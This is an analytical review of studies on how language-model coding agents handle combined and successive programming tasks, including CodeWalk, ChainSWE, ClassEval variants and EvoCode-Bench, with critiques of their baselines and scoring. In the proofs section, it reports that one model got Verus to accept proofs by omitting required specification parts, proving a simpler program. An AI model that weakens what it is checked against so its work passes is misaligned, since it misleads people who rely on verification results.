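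Laban's simulation stops at the first correct program, so it cannot show whether the model would have broken that program later. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested this with eight-message conversations in which the requirements kept growing. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later messages rarely fixed it.

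### Planning before coding

Splitting a problem can also help a model solve it. It helps most when the model can write the code but has trouble finding an approach, and when it writes each part taking the others into account. Splitting adds errors when the model follows a wrong plan or writes parts that do not fit together.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, showed the benefit of planning first with OpenAI's code-davinci-002. They gave the model eight example problems with short, numbered plans, then had it write a plan for each new problem and the whole program with that plan in its prompt. For a problem about prime Fibonacci numbers, its plan was to generate the sequence and check each number, and it put the prime check in a separate function. Without a plan, it had left out the requirement that the numbers be prime.

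On HumanEval, planning raised the model's score from 48.1% to 60.3%. Part of the gain came from having examples, since examples with code but no plans gave 52.6%. The gain was 6 points on the easiest problems and 19 on each of the two harder groups. But with ten attempts per problem, the model solved 76.3% with a plan and 75.0% without one. Planning made the model more likely to find a solution on the first try but hardly increased the number of problems it could solve.

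Planning itself takes some skill. A smaller model with 13 billion parameters scored 34.0% without plans, 30.1% with its own plans, and 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002. Writing the code one step at a time cut the score of code-davinci-002 to 28.2%, because the model often failed to stop at the end of a step. Current models are better at following such instructions, so this result may no longer apply.

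In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) separated devising an algorithm from coding it, using 83 problems from programming contests. Nineteen models attempted each problem in three ways: directly, after writing their own explanation of the algorithm, and with an explanation by the problem's setter or tester. On average, they solved 23.2% of the problems directly, 23.1% with their own explanation and 37.7% with the setter's or tester's.

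Results differed widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.9% to 45.8% with its own explanations, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 41.0% to 31.3%. Each model made only one attempt per problem, so some of this is luck. But an expert's review of 22 explanations by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shows how an incorrect explanation can do harm. Of the 15 correct explanations, 12 led to a program that passed, while none of the 7 incorrect ones did.

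Finding the idea is a large part of the difficulty, since expert explanations raised the average by more than 14 points. The models still failed most problems when they had a correct explanation. Hadhoud and colleagues regard these failures as a weakness in writing the code, but the models may have misunderstood some explanations, because the experts wrote for readers who know contest programming and left out steps. Explanations written by models were often easier to follow, and three models that wrote code from a stronger model's explanation always did at least as well as with their own. Giving a weak model a stronger model's explanation is therefore safer than asking it to write its own.

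### Writing a class in one go or method by method

In larger programs, programmers often group related functions, called methods, into a class, where the methods share data and call one another. A model can write the whole class in one answer or write the methods separately. *ClassEval* (2023) found that writing the whole class at once was best only for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The weaker models did better writing one method at a time, apparently because they had trouble with long instructions.

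Faults in the ClassEval problems distort comparisons between writing a class all at once and writing it method by method. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to the benchmark's 100 classes that corrected descriptions, function inputs and unreliable tests. Before the repairs, eight newer models completed 9.8 percentage points more classes when they wrote the whole class at once. Afterwards the difference was 4.9 points. DeepSeek-V3's method-by-method score rose from 23% to 46%, while its whole-class score rose from 45% to 47%. When a model sees its earlier methods, an error caused by one bad description can spread to later ones.

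Including a model's earlier methods in the prompt can produce worse results than leaving them out. On the repaired problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B completed 33% of the classes when it wrote the whole class at once, 28% when it wrote each method in isolation, and 16% when its earlier methods were in the prompt. For most of the larger models, writing each method in isolation gave the worst results of the three.

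*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five approaches on 300 harder classes of about nine methods each. Two of the approaches follow the dependencies between methods. One starts at the bottom, writing each method before the methods that use it, and the other starts at the top and reverses this order. The table shows the share of classes that passed all tests.

| Model | Whole class | Methods in listed order | From the bottom | From the top | Methods in isolation |
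|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6% | 37.9% | 46.3% | 45.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 44.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 48.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 38.3% | 38.6% | 35.3% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 34.7% | 17.7% |

Every model did worst when it wrote each method in isolation. In one example, part of a class stored a value as `_session_id` and another part looked for `session_id`, so the program crashed. Each part made sense alone, but the model had written it without seeing the name used in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 1.3%, and only 8% of its individual methods passed, so a fault in assembling the pieces may also have contributed.

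Following the dependencies helped GPT-5.1 by 9.4 points and hurt Kimi-K2 by 13.6. Splitting may have helped GPT-5.1 avoid a problem with long answers rather than with programming, because its score for whole classes was well below that of a much smaller open model. Kimi-K2 became less consistent. With five attempts per class, it solved 54.0% when it started from the bottom, almost as many as the 56.0% it solved when it wrote each class all at once.

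ClassEval-Pro concludes that the main difficulty is coordinating the methods. The better evidence for this comes from the failed programs. Among 100 partly correct classes that a model had written method by method, 53 failed mainly because of a broken dependency, such as a missing field or changed inputs. The paper also points out that Qwen3-480B got 84.2% of methods right but only 45.6% of classes. This gap is weak evidence because independent failures would produce an even larger one. With nine methods per class, only about 21% of classes would be correct. The model did much better than that, presumably because its failures were concentrated in the harder classes.

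### Adding tests and hints

Splitting a problem helps most when the model can check each part before moving on. Liang and colleagues had models work out how the methods in a class depend on each other, write them in dependency order, and run tests after each one. A model could make up to three repairs per method. This raised the share of correct classes by 12 to 26 percentage points over the best of the simpler approaches, to as much as 71%.

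The simpler approaches had no tests to run and no chance to repair their code, so splitting alone does not explain this gain. A fair comparison would give a model that writes the whole class the same tests and the same number of repairs. Each model also put the methods in an order that violated the true dependencies in 3 to 11 of the 100 classes, often because the method names suggested a different workflow.

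Hints from another model help less dependably. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues divided 55 tasks into requirements that depend on one another. One task is to load a set of tweets, clean the text, convert the words to numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. A second model, which could see a reference solution, gave hints about the unmet requirements, and the model under test revised its program. With hints from GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini did better than the other four models, but GPT-4.1-mini itself did worse with the hints than without them.

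A requirement in this test counts as passed only if everything it depends on has passed. If the program cannot load the tweets, it scores zero, even if the rest of the code is correct. To measure the later parts fairly, a tester should supply a correct version of the earlier ones. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement of each requirement, and that model accepted only 92.6% of the requirements when judging the reference solutions.

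## Testing with longer combinations of coding problems

Most of the combined problems described so far have two parts. If models have trouble combining solutions, longer combinations should make that trouble easier to see. In October 2026, Fang and colleagues published CodeWalk, a generator that joins up to ten existing problems. They used it to test two leading models of that year, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B.

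### How CodeWalk builds a task

CodeWalk treats existing problems as points in a network and collects them by walking from one to the next:

1. It starts with single problems, each with a reference solution and an automatic check.
2. It links two problems if they can be combined. Two bugs are linked if their fixes change the same file. For the other kinds of task, one program must produce a type of output that the next accepts as input.
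3. It picks a problem at random, then keeps adding a random unused problem that is linked to the ones it has, until there are N. If it gets stuck, it starts again.
4. It puts the N problems into one program and derives a joint reference solution.
5. It admits the task only if every part is still unsolved in the combined program and the joint reference solution passes the check that will grade the models.

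Making a longer task only requires taking a longer walk. Fang and colleagues made more than 1,700 tasks this way, and the slowest kind took about four hours of computing.

Only 25% of the candidate pairs of bugs and 11% of the candidate triples passed the admission checks. A group can fail, for example, because one of its bugs did not yet exist in the version of the code that the task uses. The first check is weaker for proofs, where Fang and colleagues confirm only that the program as a whole is unproved.

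### Two bugs in python-tabulate

One task combines two bugs in python-tabulate, a library that prints data as text tables. In the first, if the column of row labels had a name, the library added that name to the headers even when the user had hidden the labels, which moved every header one place to the right. The fix adds the name only when the labels are visible.

The second bug concerns the setting `headers="firstrow"`, which turns the first row of the data into headers. An empty table has no first row, so the library used the word "firstrow" itself and made each letter a header. The fix adds a case that leaves the headers empty.

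CodeWalk starts with the version of the library before either fix and adds the tests for both. The agent receives the code, the names of the failing tests and a warning that there are several bugs, but no description of the bugs or their number. It can run the tests any number of times but may not edit them, and it succeeds if all the listed tests pass. Fang and colleagues don't check whether the repair breaks anything else, so their scoring is more lenient than that of most bug-repair leaderboards.

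Both bugs are in the same function, but the fixes change different lines and each works without the other. Bugs in the same file therefore don't necessarily interfere with each other, and a model that fixes each bug alone but not both together may have failed for some other reason.

### Scores on the four kinds of task

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. The numbers in brackets are the independence baseline, calculated from the model's score on single parts.

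| Task and model | One part | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repairing bugs** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 | 86.5 (100) | 78.6 (100) | – |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.0 | 61.5 (67) | 43.5 (55) | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5 | 17.5 (19) | 6.5 (8) | – |
| **Completing proofs** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0 | 69.0 (88) | 35.0 (83) | 0.0 (54) |
| Kimi-K3 | 87.9 | 69.6 (77) | 57.9 (68) | 0.0 (28) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 0.0 (1) | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) |
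| **Judging running time** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 (47) | 57.5 (33) | 35.0 (2) |
| Kimi-K3 | 63.8 | 60.0 (41) | 48.8 (26) | 38.8 (1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 3.8 (29) | 1.3 (16) | 1.3 (0) |
| **Judging equivalence** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.8 | 90.2 (98) | 89.3 (96) | 72.3 (89) |
| Kimi-K3 | 95.3 | 87.8 (91) | 90.5 (87) | 73.3 (62) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1 | 57.3 (63) | 50.0 (49) | 10.8 (10) |

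### Bug repair and proofs

GPT-5.6-Sol's drop in bug repair from single bugs to triples is hard to attribute to chance. It solved all 200 single-bug tasks, which gives a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 98%. A model that fixes 98% of single bugs should fix about 94% of triples, but GPT-5.6-Sol fixed 78.6%.

The evidence for Kimi-K3 is weaker. Its single-bug score has an interval of 76% to 87%, so its expected score on triples could be from 44% to 65%. The interval for its actual score, 36% to 51%, overlaps that range. Qwen3.5-9B scores close to its baseline, so separate failures are enough to explain its decline.

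These baselines also assume that the single bugs are as hard as those in the combinations. A triple can only come from a repository with at least three linked bugs, and such bugs may be harder than average. *R-Horizon* (2025), which joins mathematics, coding and web search problems, avoids this assumption by multiplying the success rates of the particular problems in each combination.

For the proofs, the models worked with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. In one two-part task, the first function takes the last letter of each string in a list, and the second checks whether those letters include a z. For "az" and "by", the first returns z and y, and the second returns true. CodeWalk removes the statements of what each function guarantees and the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The model has to supply both so that Verus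 can prove the whole chain.

Chaining the functions adds some difficulty of its own, because each function's guarantee must be strong enough to support the steps that follow. With three functions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 35%, far below the expected 83%. It also scored 23 points lower than Kimi-K3, which it had beaten on single functions. Kimi-K3 fell short of its expected scores with two and three functions, but by small enough margins that chance could explain them.

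No model completed a proof with ten functions. In 19 of these tasks, Verus accepted what GPT-5.6-Sol wrote, but the model had left out required parts of the specification and so had proved a simpler program. The set-up may also have been too restrictive. A model gets ten rounds of repairs however long the chain is, and each repair can use at most 4,096 tokens, which may be too few to rewrite a long program. GPT-5.6-Sol had used all ten rounds in every verification failure with two or three functions.

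### When the answer is a single label

The independence baseline fits the other two kinds of task poorly. It assumes that a mistake on any part makes the whole answer wrong, which is true when every bug needs a fix. But if the answer is one label for the whole program, a model can misjudge a part and still choose the right label.

The model reads a chain of Python programs and picks one of seven classes, such as linear or quadratic, to describe how the chain's running time grows with input size. It has to keep track of how much data each program passes on. If the first program turns n numbers into n² numbers, a second program that normally takes n log n steps will take about n² log n. But confusing two fast classes doesn't change the answer if a later program is much slower. The two stronger models therefore score far above the baseline, but this doesn't show that they are good at combining.

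The decline from one part to ten is also hard to interpret, because CodeWalk filters the chains. It keeps a chain only if the correct class for the whole differs from that of its slowest part, so that a model can't answer correctly just by finding the slowest part. This filter can't apply to a single program, which is its own slowest part. It removed 17% of the two-part chains, 43% of the three-part chains and 96% of the ten-part chains. The remaining ten-part chains are therefore very unusual, and some of GPT-5.6-Sol's fall from 68.8% to 35.0% may come from the filter. Testing the models on a sample of the rejected chains would show how much.

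Some of the labels may also be wrong. In the example Fang and colleagues print, the first function returns a single number, and the second compares that number with the entries of a grid. Receiving one number doesn't slow the second function, so the whole program should be in the same class as its slowest part. The filter should then have rejected it, so either the label for the whole program or the label for one of its parts is wrong.

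Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% to 3.8% because it usually timed out on combined programs without giving an answer. Timeouts made up nearly all its failures on these programs. This shows that the small model needs more time or more tokens for longer programs, but it doesn't show whether the model would have got them right.

For the equivalence tasks, CodeWalk starts with pairs of short Java methods. It chains the first method of each pair into one program and the second methods into another, and the model's task is to determine whether the two programs always do the same thing. Every pair is equivalent in half the tasks, and the rest include one pair that isn't.

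With ten pairs, Kimi-K3 scored 73.3%, above the 62% that the formula p^N predicts. But guessing would score 50% on these tasks however long the chain is, whereas p^N eventually falls to zero. A better baseline treats the two halves separately. Suppose the model correctly recognises a share e of equivalent pairs and a share d of differing pairs, and calls the whole program different as soon as it thinks any pair differs. Its expected scores are

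equivalent programs: e^N

differing programs: 1 − (1 − d) × e^(N − 1)

On single pairs, Kimi-K3 recognised 97.7% of the equivalent ones and 93.0% of the differing ones. At those rates, with ten pairs it should get about 79% of the equivalent programs right and 94% of the differing ones, or 87% overall, but it got 51% and 94%. GPT-5.6-Sol had expected scores of 79% and 100%, and got 46% and 99%. Both models fell short almost entirely because they called too many equivalent programs different.

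Even this comparison is unreliable, because the 97.7% figure represents just 42 out of 43 pairs, and its interval runs from 88% to nearly 100%. Raising that range to the tenth power gives an expected score between 28% and 96%. Fang and colleagues had confirmed 994 equivalent pairs by running them, so they could have tested many more single pairs to get a useful baseline.

The models might also sometimes be right when they are marked wrong. CodeWalk counts programs as equivalent if human reviewers judged each pair equivalent and the tests found no difference. Tests can miss a rare difference, and a chain of ten pairs has more places where this could happen.

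Qwen3.5-9B scored 10.8%, which happens to be close to its baseline of 10% but is far below what a coin toss would score. The score is probably this low because the model often ran out of tokens before giving a verdict, which counts as a wrong answer.

### Interference errors

Fang and colleagues call a failed bug-repair task an interference error if the model had fixed each of its bugs when given that bug alone. Among failed tasks whose bugs the model had all attempted separately, interference errors made up all of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, 39% of Kimi-K3's and 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's. They conclude that for models that can fix the individual bugs, the main difficulty is having several bugs in the same place.

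However, the share of interference errors has to rise as a model gets better at fixing single bugs. If a model can fix every bug alone, all its failures on combined tasks count as interference errors, whatever their cause. Its share is then 100% whether it fails one combined task or a hundred.

Chance alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a model fixes any bug with probability p on each attempt, and combining bugs makes no difference. When it fails a combined task, the probability that it fixed all N bugs in the separate tests is still p^N. With the single-bug scores above, the expected share of "interference errors" would be 8% to 19% for Qwen3.5-9B, 55% to 67% for Kimi-K3, and 100% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The actual shares are no higher. Real bugs differ in difficulty, which would lower the expected shares, but measuring by how much would require repeated attempts.

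The composition percentage is more informative because it counts successes as well as failures. GPT-5.6-Sol solved all the single-bug tasks, so its composition percentage should be close to its scores of 86.5% for pairs and 78.6% for triples. Those figures are good evidence that fixing several bugs is harder for it than fixing one, but they don't show that its repairs interfered with one another.

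A tester could look for actual interference by examining the failed repairs. If the agent fixed one bug and a later edit broke that fix, the term "interference" is justified. If the agent never touched the second bug, the problem is search or persistence. It would also help to test each bug alone in the combined task's code base, because a later bug may otherwise be tested alone in a newer version of the code.

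### Other reasons for failing longer tasks

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that not knowing the number of bugs may make the task harder. The agent sees one list of failing tests and has to work out which failures come from the same bug. But it can see which tests still fail after each repair, so the missing number should matter less than it would if the tests were hidden. Telling the agent the number in half the runs would show whether it makes a difference.

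The fixed budget is a more serious concern. A bug-repair run ends after 100 turns, 25 minutes or $1.50 of model use, whether there is one bug or three, but the independence baseline gives each bug a full budget. The agent can run the tests that determine its score, so it should usually notice when a bug remains, and it could then easily fail by running out of budget. Fang and colleagues count runs that hit a limit as failures but don't report how many of the failed repairs hit one. The cost limit also gives an expensive model fewer turns than a cheap one. A fairer test would allow three times the budget for three bugs.

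A larger budget would not necessarily solve the problem, though. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested agents in several simulated work settings on long tasks made up of many smaller goals. On the largest tasks, 54% of the failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half their tool calls left. This shows that agents sometimes stop far too early, although the tasks were not specifically about coding.

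Putting several unrelated problems in one prompt can also lower a model's accuracy. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined two to five unrelated LiveCodeBench problems in each prompt and scored each answer separately. DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy fell from 63.4% on single problems to 40.8% on combined ones, while the stronger o4-mini's fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. Raising the answer length limit made almost no difference. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 often ignored some of the questions and answered mainly the first.

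The experiment tested models from 2025, and GPT-5.6-Sol may well be better at keeping track of a list. But the experiment shows that CodeWalk lacks a comparison with unlinked bugs. A tester could give an agent three unlinked bugs in three separate libraries, with the same total budget as for three linked bugs in one file. If the agent does equally badly on both, the cause is the amount of work. Only a lower score on the linked bugs would be evidence that shared code makes the repairs harder.

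*R-Horizon* made this kind of comparison for mathematics. It gave a 7-billion-parameter model several problems at once, either unrelated or linked so that each depended on the previous answer. The model scored below the independence baseline on both types, and clearly lower on the linked problems. For that model at least, both the number of problems and the links between them affected its score.

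### Earlier chains of two and three programs

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), who also made CodeWalk, had already built shorter chains in April for *Playing Psychic*. They joined two or three programs by matching each program's output type to the next one's input type. The problems came from three benchmarks: CRUXEval, where a model predicts what a Python function will return; SAFIM, where it fills in a missing block of code; and CodeLingua, where it translates a program into another language. The table shows the scores in percent for two reasoning models.

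| Task | DeepSeek-R1: one, two, three | QwQ-32B: one, two, three |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting output | 94.1, 79.1, 79.3 | 82.6, 74.5, 72.4 |
| Filling in a block | 69.5, 17.4, 16.2 | 48.9, 12.9, 9.4 |
| Java to C | 94.0, 91.6, 90.0 | 84.4, 72.0, 55.0 |
| Python to C | 82.4, 86.0, 85.2 | 65.6, 60.2, 46.0 |
| Java to Fortran | 58.4, 52.8, 48.0 | 42.4, 27.6, 11.3 |

The most dramatic result is for filling in blocks, where DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 69.5% to 17.4% when a second program was added. If success on each program were independent, the expected score would be 48%. Fang and colleagues found that the models failed to track what one program passed to the next, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

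The answer format also changed between one program and two. For a single program, the model had to return only the missing code as plain text. For two or three programs, it had to return JSON, a structured data format, with one entry per program. Code inside JSON needs special marks for line breaks and quotation marks, and one mistake can make the whole answer unreadable. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by only about one point from two programs to three, where the format stayed the same. Such a small drop would be odd if combining programs were the main problem, so the format change is a plausible cause of the larger drop from one program to two. Asking for JSON with single programs too would have separated the two effects.

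The translation results show the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.2% on chains of three Python programs, higher than its 82.4% on single programs and the 56% expected if successes were independent. The prompts differed here as well, and those for chains explained in detail how the translated program should handle input and output, which may have prevented some mistakes.

As in the planet task, a chain may leave some of a part's requirements untested. In an example from *Playing Psychic*, the first function returns "space" if a text consists only of spaces and "no" otherwise. The second function replaces certain letters and counts how often each letter then occurs. It only receives one of those two words, so the answer is always five ones or two ones. A model could misunderstand how to count repeated letters without the tests detecting the error.

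### Newer models

There appear to be no published CodeWalk scores for models newer than GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) and *FeatureArc* (2026) test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but they present requests one after another, and each change builds on the agent's own earlier code.

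## Testing with successive changes to one code base

Software maintenance combines problems over time. After an agent fixes a bug, the next request starts from the changed code, so its fix becomes part of the next problem even if the agent never sees the two problems together.

A later request can fail because an earlier change was wrong and left the code broken. It can also fail after earlier changes that worked, for example because they made the code harder to extend. Only the second kind of failure counts as brittleness here, because the model has solved the earlier parts. To find such failures, a tester has to record which of the agent's earlier changes passed their tests, and give the agent the same later request twice, once from a correct starting point and once from its own code.

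### Three bugs in a row

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. Almost all the chains have three bugs, in the order in which the developers fixed them, and the fixes within a chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. The researchers replayed the developers' own fixes to confirm that each chain can be solved. Seven models then attempted the chains under three conditions:

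1. Before each bug, the researchers reset the code and applied the developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs.
2. The agent kept its own earlier fixes, right or wrong, but started a new conversation for each bug.
3. The agent kept both its earlier fixes and its conversation history.

An agent that failed on one bug continued to the next. It had up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per bug, so the total budget grew with the number of bugs, unlike in CodeWalk.

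On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they built on their own fixes. The second rate was almost the same, at 36.9%, when the conversation history was kept. The table shows the success rates in percent for the first, second and third bugs in the 97 chains of three. The last column, the independence baseline, is the chance of fixing a bug and every bug before it, calculated from the scores on correct code.

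| Model | From correct code | On its own fixes | Baseline for second and third bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2, 70.4, 75.9 | 62.5, 40.5, 28.2 | 43, 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.0, 68.0, 72.0 | 60.0, 38.0, 24.0 | 41, 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5, 68.5, 71.0 | 61.0, 39.0, 24.5 | 41, 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1, 63.9, 66.3 | 59.8, 36.1, 19.6 | 38, 25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.2, 61.9, 59.1 | 50.5, 32.0, 21.6 | 31, 18 |
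| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.2, 58.1, 56.4 | 51.9, 33.7, 20.6 | 30, 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3, 48.8, 53.3 | 44.7, 24.7, 15.1 | 22, 12 |

All seven models did much worse with each successive bug when they built on their own earlier fixes. The later bugs were not harder, since every model did better on the third bug than on the first when it started from correct code.

### Most of the drop follows an earlier failure

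The scores on the models' own fixes are all within six points of the baseline. The decline is therefore about what one would expect if the agents worked equally well on their own code and each failed fix caused every later fix in the chain to fail.

The scores for whole chains support this reading. An agent solves a chain only if all its fixes pass, so a failure that causes later ones doesn't lower this score any further. On average, the agents solved 20.0% of the chains when they started each bug from correct code and 17.0% when they built on their own fixes. The score fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and set-up, so building on their own fixes probably does make the task harder for agents, but by much less than the fall from 58.9% to 36.5% suggests.

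An early failure can cause a later one when the later fix needs code that the earlier fix should have added. The scoring may also count the same failure twice. A fix has to pass the tests for its own bug without failing any test that passed before. If those earlier tests include some that pass only once the previous bugs are fixed, an agent that didn't fix the first bug can fail the second one for the same reason. This seems to have happened in one of the examples that Jin and colleagues print. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a script to reproduce a bug in a Python library but never changed the library. It then failed the next bug, partly because tests listed as previously passing did not pass in its version of the code.

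*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) avoids this confusion. Its agents receive 20 requests one at a time, and after each one the grader runs the hidden tests for all the requests so far. This shows whether an error is new, left over from an earlier request, or now repaired. Leftover errors seem to be common. In *FeatureArc*, agents extend one feature in up to ten stages. They left an earlier error unnoticed in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, and their own tests rarely covered the earlier stages.

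### Chain errors

Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the agent fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. In the basic set-up, 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%) were chain errors. The share rose from 43% for second bugs to 52% for third bugs.

Chance can produce chain errors, as it can interference errors in CodeWalk. The agents fixed roughly two-thirds of these later bugs when they started from correct code, so up to about two-thirds of the failures could count as chain errors even if the earlier fixes did no harm.

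When the researchers could trace a chain error to a single shared file, the earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as too much. An agent did too much in the hardware-design library Amaranth, where it rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of them, and all eight of its tests failed. In the medical-imaging library MONAI, an agent did too little when it edited only the two files that the bug report named. The developers had also reorganised three others, and a later test relied on those changes.

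The MONAI agent may have done what its user wanted. The bug report did not mention the other three files, and the agents' instructions were to make the "minimal changes" that would satisfy the report. Jin and colleagues judge whether an agent did "too little" by comparing its work with the developers' fix, which can include changes that nobody asked for.

They acknowledge that some later tests require things that no earlier bug report mentioned, and estimate that this affects a small portion of the failures, but they give no count. A tester could get one by checking whether the earlier fix passed its own tests. If it did, a person could read the earlier report and judge whether it called for the missing change.

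In 40% of the chain errors, a test that should have kept passing failed. In another 25%, the agent left the new bug unfixed but broke nothing else. In the remaining 34%, it produced no usable fix or the tests could not start. For example, GPT-5.5 changed two of the seven files that developers had changed to fix a bug in a Brazilian utilities library, and the test suite for the next bug then failed to load. Jin and colleagues describe the 40% as cases where the agent broke working code, but some of those tests may never have passed in the agent's version.

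### How far to trust the size of the drop

The way Jin and colleagues selected chains probably makes the drop look larger. They kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half its bugs when starting from code that included the developers' earlier fixes. They reasonably wanted to exclude chains whose bugs were too hard, but this rule favours bugs that are easy with those fixes in place, whether or not they are easy without them. Qwen3.7-Max was not one of the seven models tested, so its lucky passes do not directly inflate their scores.

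The published figures are also inconsistent. An appendix groups the bugs by the test set they came from, and in every group the agents fixed at least 36.7% of them with their history and at least 37.2% without it, so the average without history cannot be 36.5%. In this breakdown, the agents' fix rate was only 2 to 10 points lower when they built on their own fixes.

The scores by position have a similar problem. They imply about 900 failures on second and third bugs in the basic set-up, but the analysis of chain errors includes only 663. The agents may never have attempted some of the later bugs, which would count as failures in only one of the calculations. Until someone explains the difference, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

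### Keeping, summarising or delegating the context

An agent that works through several tasks accumulates a long record of files, commands and test results. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of managing it. The basic set-up keeps the full record in the model's context, the text it can process at one time. The second replaces older messages with a summary once the record passes 50,000 tokens. The third uses sub-agents, separate model calls that read and edit files, to keep the files' contents out of the main conversation. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over the seven models.

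| Set-up | From correct code | On its own fixes | Own fixes and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 61.3 | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| Summaries | 62.4 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| Sub-agents | 53.2 | 31.2 | 32.7 |

When agents built on their own fixes, they lost 33% of their score with the full record, 40% with summaries and 41% with sub-agents. However, using sub-agents also lowered scores when the agents started from correct code, from 61.8% to 36.2% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 64.8% to 37.8% for GPT-5.4-nano. Much of the problem with sub-agents is therefore unrelated to successive tasks.

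The chains were also too short to need much compression. Even with the history of earlier bugs, the full record peaked at about 64,000 tokens on average, while the models could take in between 200,000 and a million. Summaries may be more useful on work too long to fit in full.

Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited from its history, with its average score rising from 42.2% to 46.8%. The gain came entirely from the set-ups with summaries and sub-agents. With the full record, its score fell from 49.0% to 47.4%, and the cost per chain rose from $5.60 to $6.40. Starting a new conversation for each bug is therefore a sensible default for short chains like these.

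### Requirements that change

In ChainSWE, each bug report adds to what the program should do, but users also change their minds. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds of requests, some of which overturn earlier ones. In one task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing data files. In the fifth round, the user asks for a different method of computing checksums, which are used to detect changes to a file. In the tenth, the user asks the agent to rename the field that stores the checksums. After each round, the tests cover every requirement that still applies.

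The main score gives no credit for rounds after the first failure. It counts a round as passed if any of four attempts reaches and passes it. For comparison, each agent also attempted every round once, starting from a correct version of the earlier work. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0% on its own code and 76.7% from correct code. GPT-5.5 scored 52.4% and 74.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score from correct code, 78.9%, but scored only 44.0% on its own code.

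Shen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the state of the agents' own code, but stopping at the first failure would produce a gap anyway. Suppose an agent has a 76.7% chance of passing any round, whoever wrote the existing code. In a nine-round task, which is about average, it would earn 33% of the credit in a single attempt. The best of four attempts would earn about 69% if passing each round were random in every attempt, but still only 33% if the agent failed the same rounds every time. Claude Opus 4.7's 54.0% lies between the two, so it could have earned that score without being hindered by its own code.

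They also report that 57% of the failed rounds were solvable from correct code. This figure seems to include rounds that the agents never attempted because they had already failed an earlier one. In the logs, only 54 runs failed in round six, yet the calculation counts 2,931 failures in round seven.

In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that added something, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that overturned it. The order of the rounds could explain most of this difference, because a first round has no earlier behaviour to change and average pass rates fell from 46.7% in the first round to 36.4% in the second and 26.9% in the third.

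The failed programs are better evidence that changed requirements cause their own kind of failure. When a request overturned an earlier one, about 15% of the failures came from programs that still followed the old rule. A model makes a similar mistake when it writes the original HumanEval solution after a tester has changed one requirement, but here the agent wrote the old solution itself. Missed requirements were far more common, accounting for 72% of the failures in those rounds.

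### Upgrading a package version by version

*SWE-CHAIN* (2026) uses larger steps. Agents upgrade nine Python packages, including Flask and pytest, through 155 successive versions arranged in 12 chains. At each step, the agent starts a new session with the code it produced in the previous step and a list of required changes. GPT-5.4 compiled these lists from the official release notes and code. If the hidden tests reveal a problem such as a failed import, the agent gets one chance to repair it.

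Nine combinations of model and agent software passed an average of 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 60.8%. The scoring is more careful than ChainSWE's in one respect, because it counts an old test as broken only if that test passed on the agent's previous version of the code, so the same failure isn't counted again at each step.

But no agent attempted an upgrade from the correct previous version, so although the scores show that long maintenance work is hard, they cannot show whether agents would do better on a single upgrade. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that a later result in any such sequence depends on both the task and the starting code. It compares results in pairs instead, to measure how an agent's accepted changes affect what later agents achieve.

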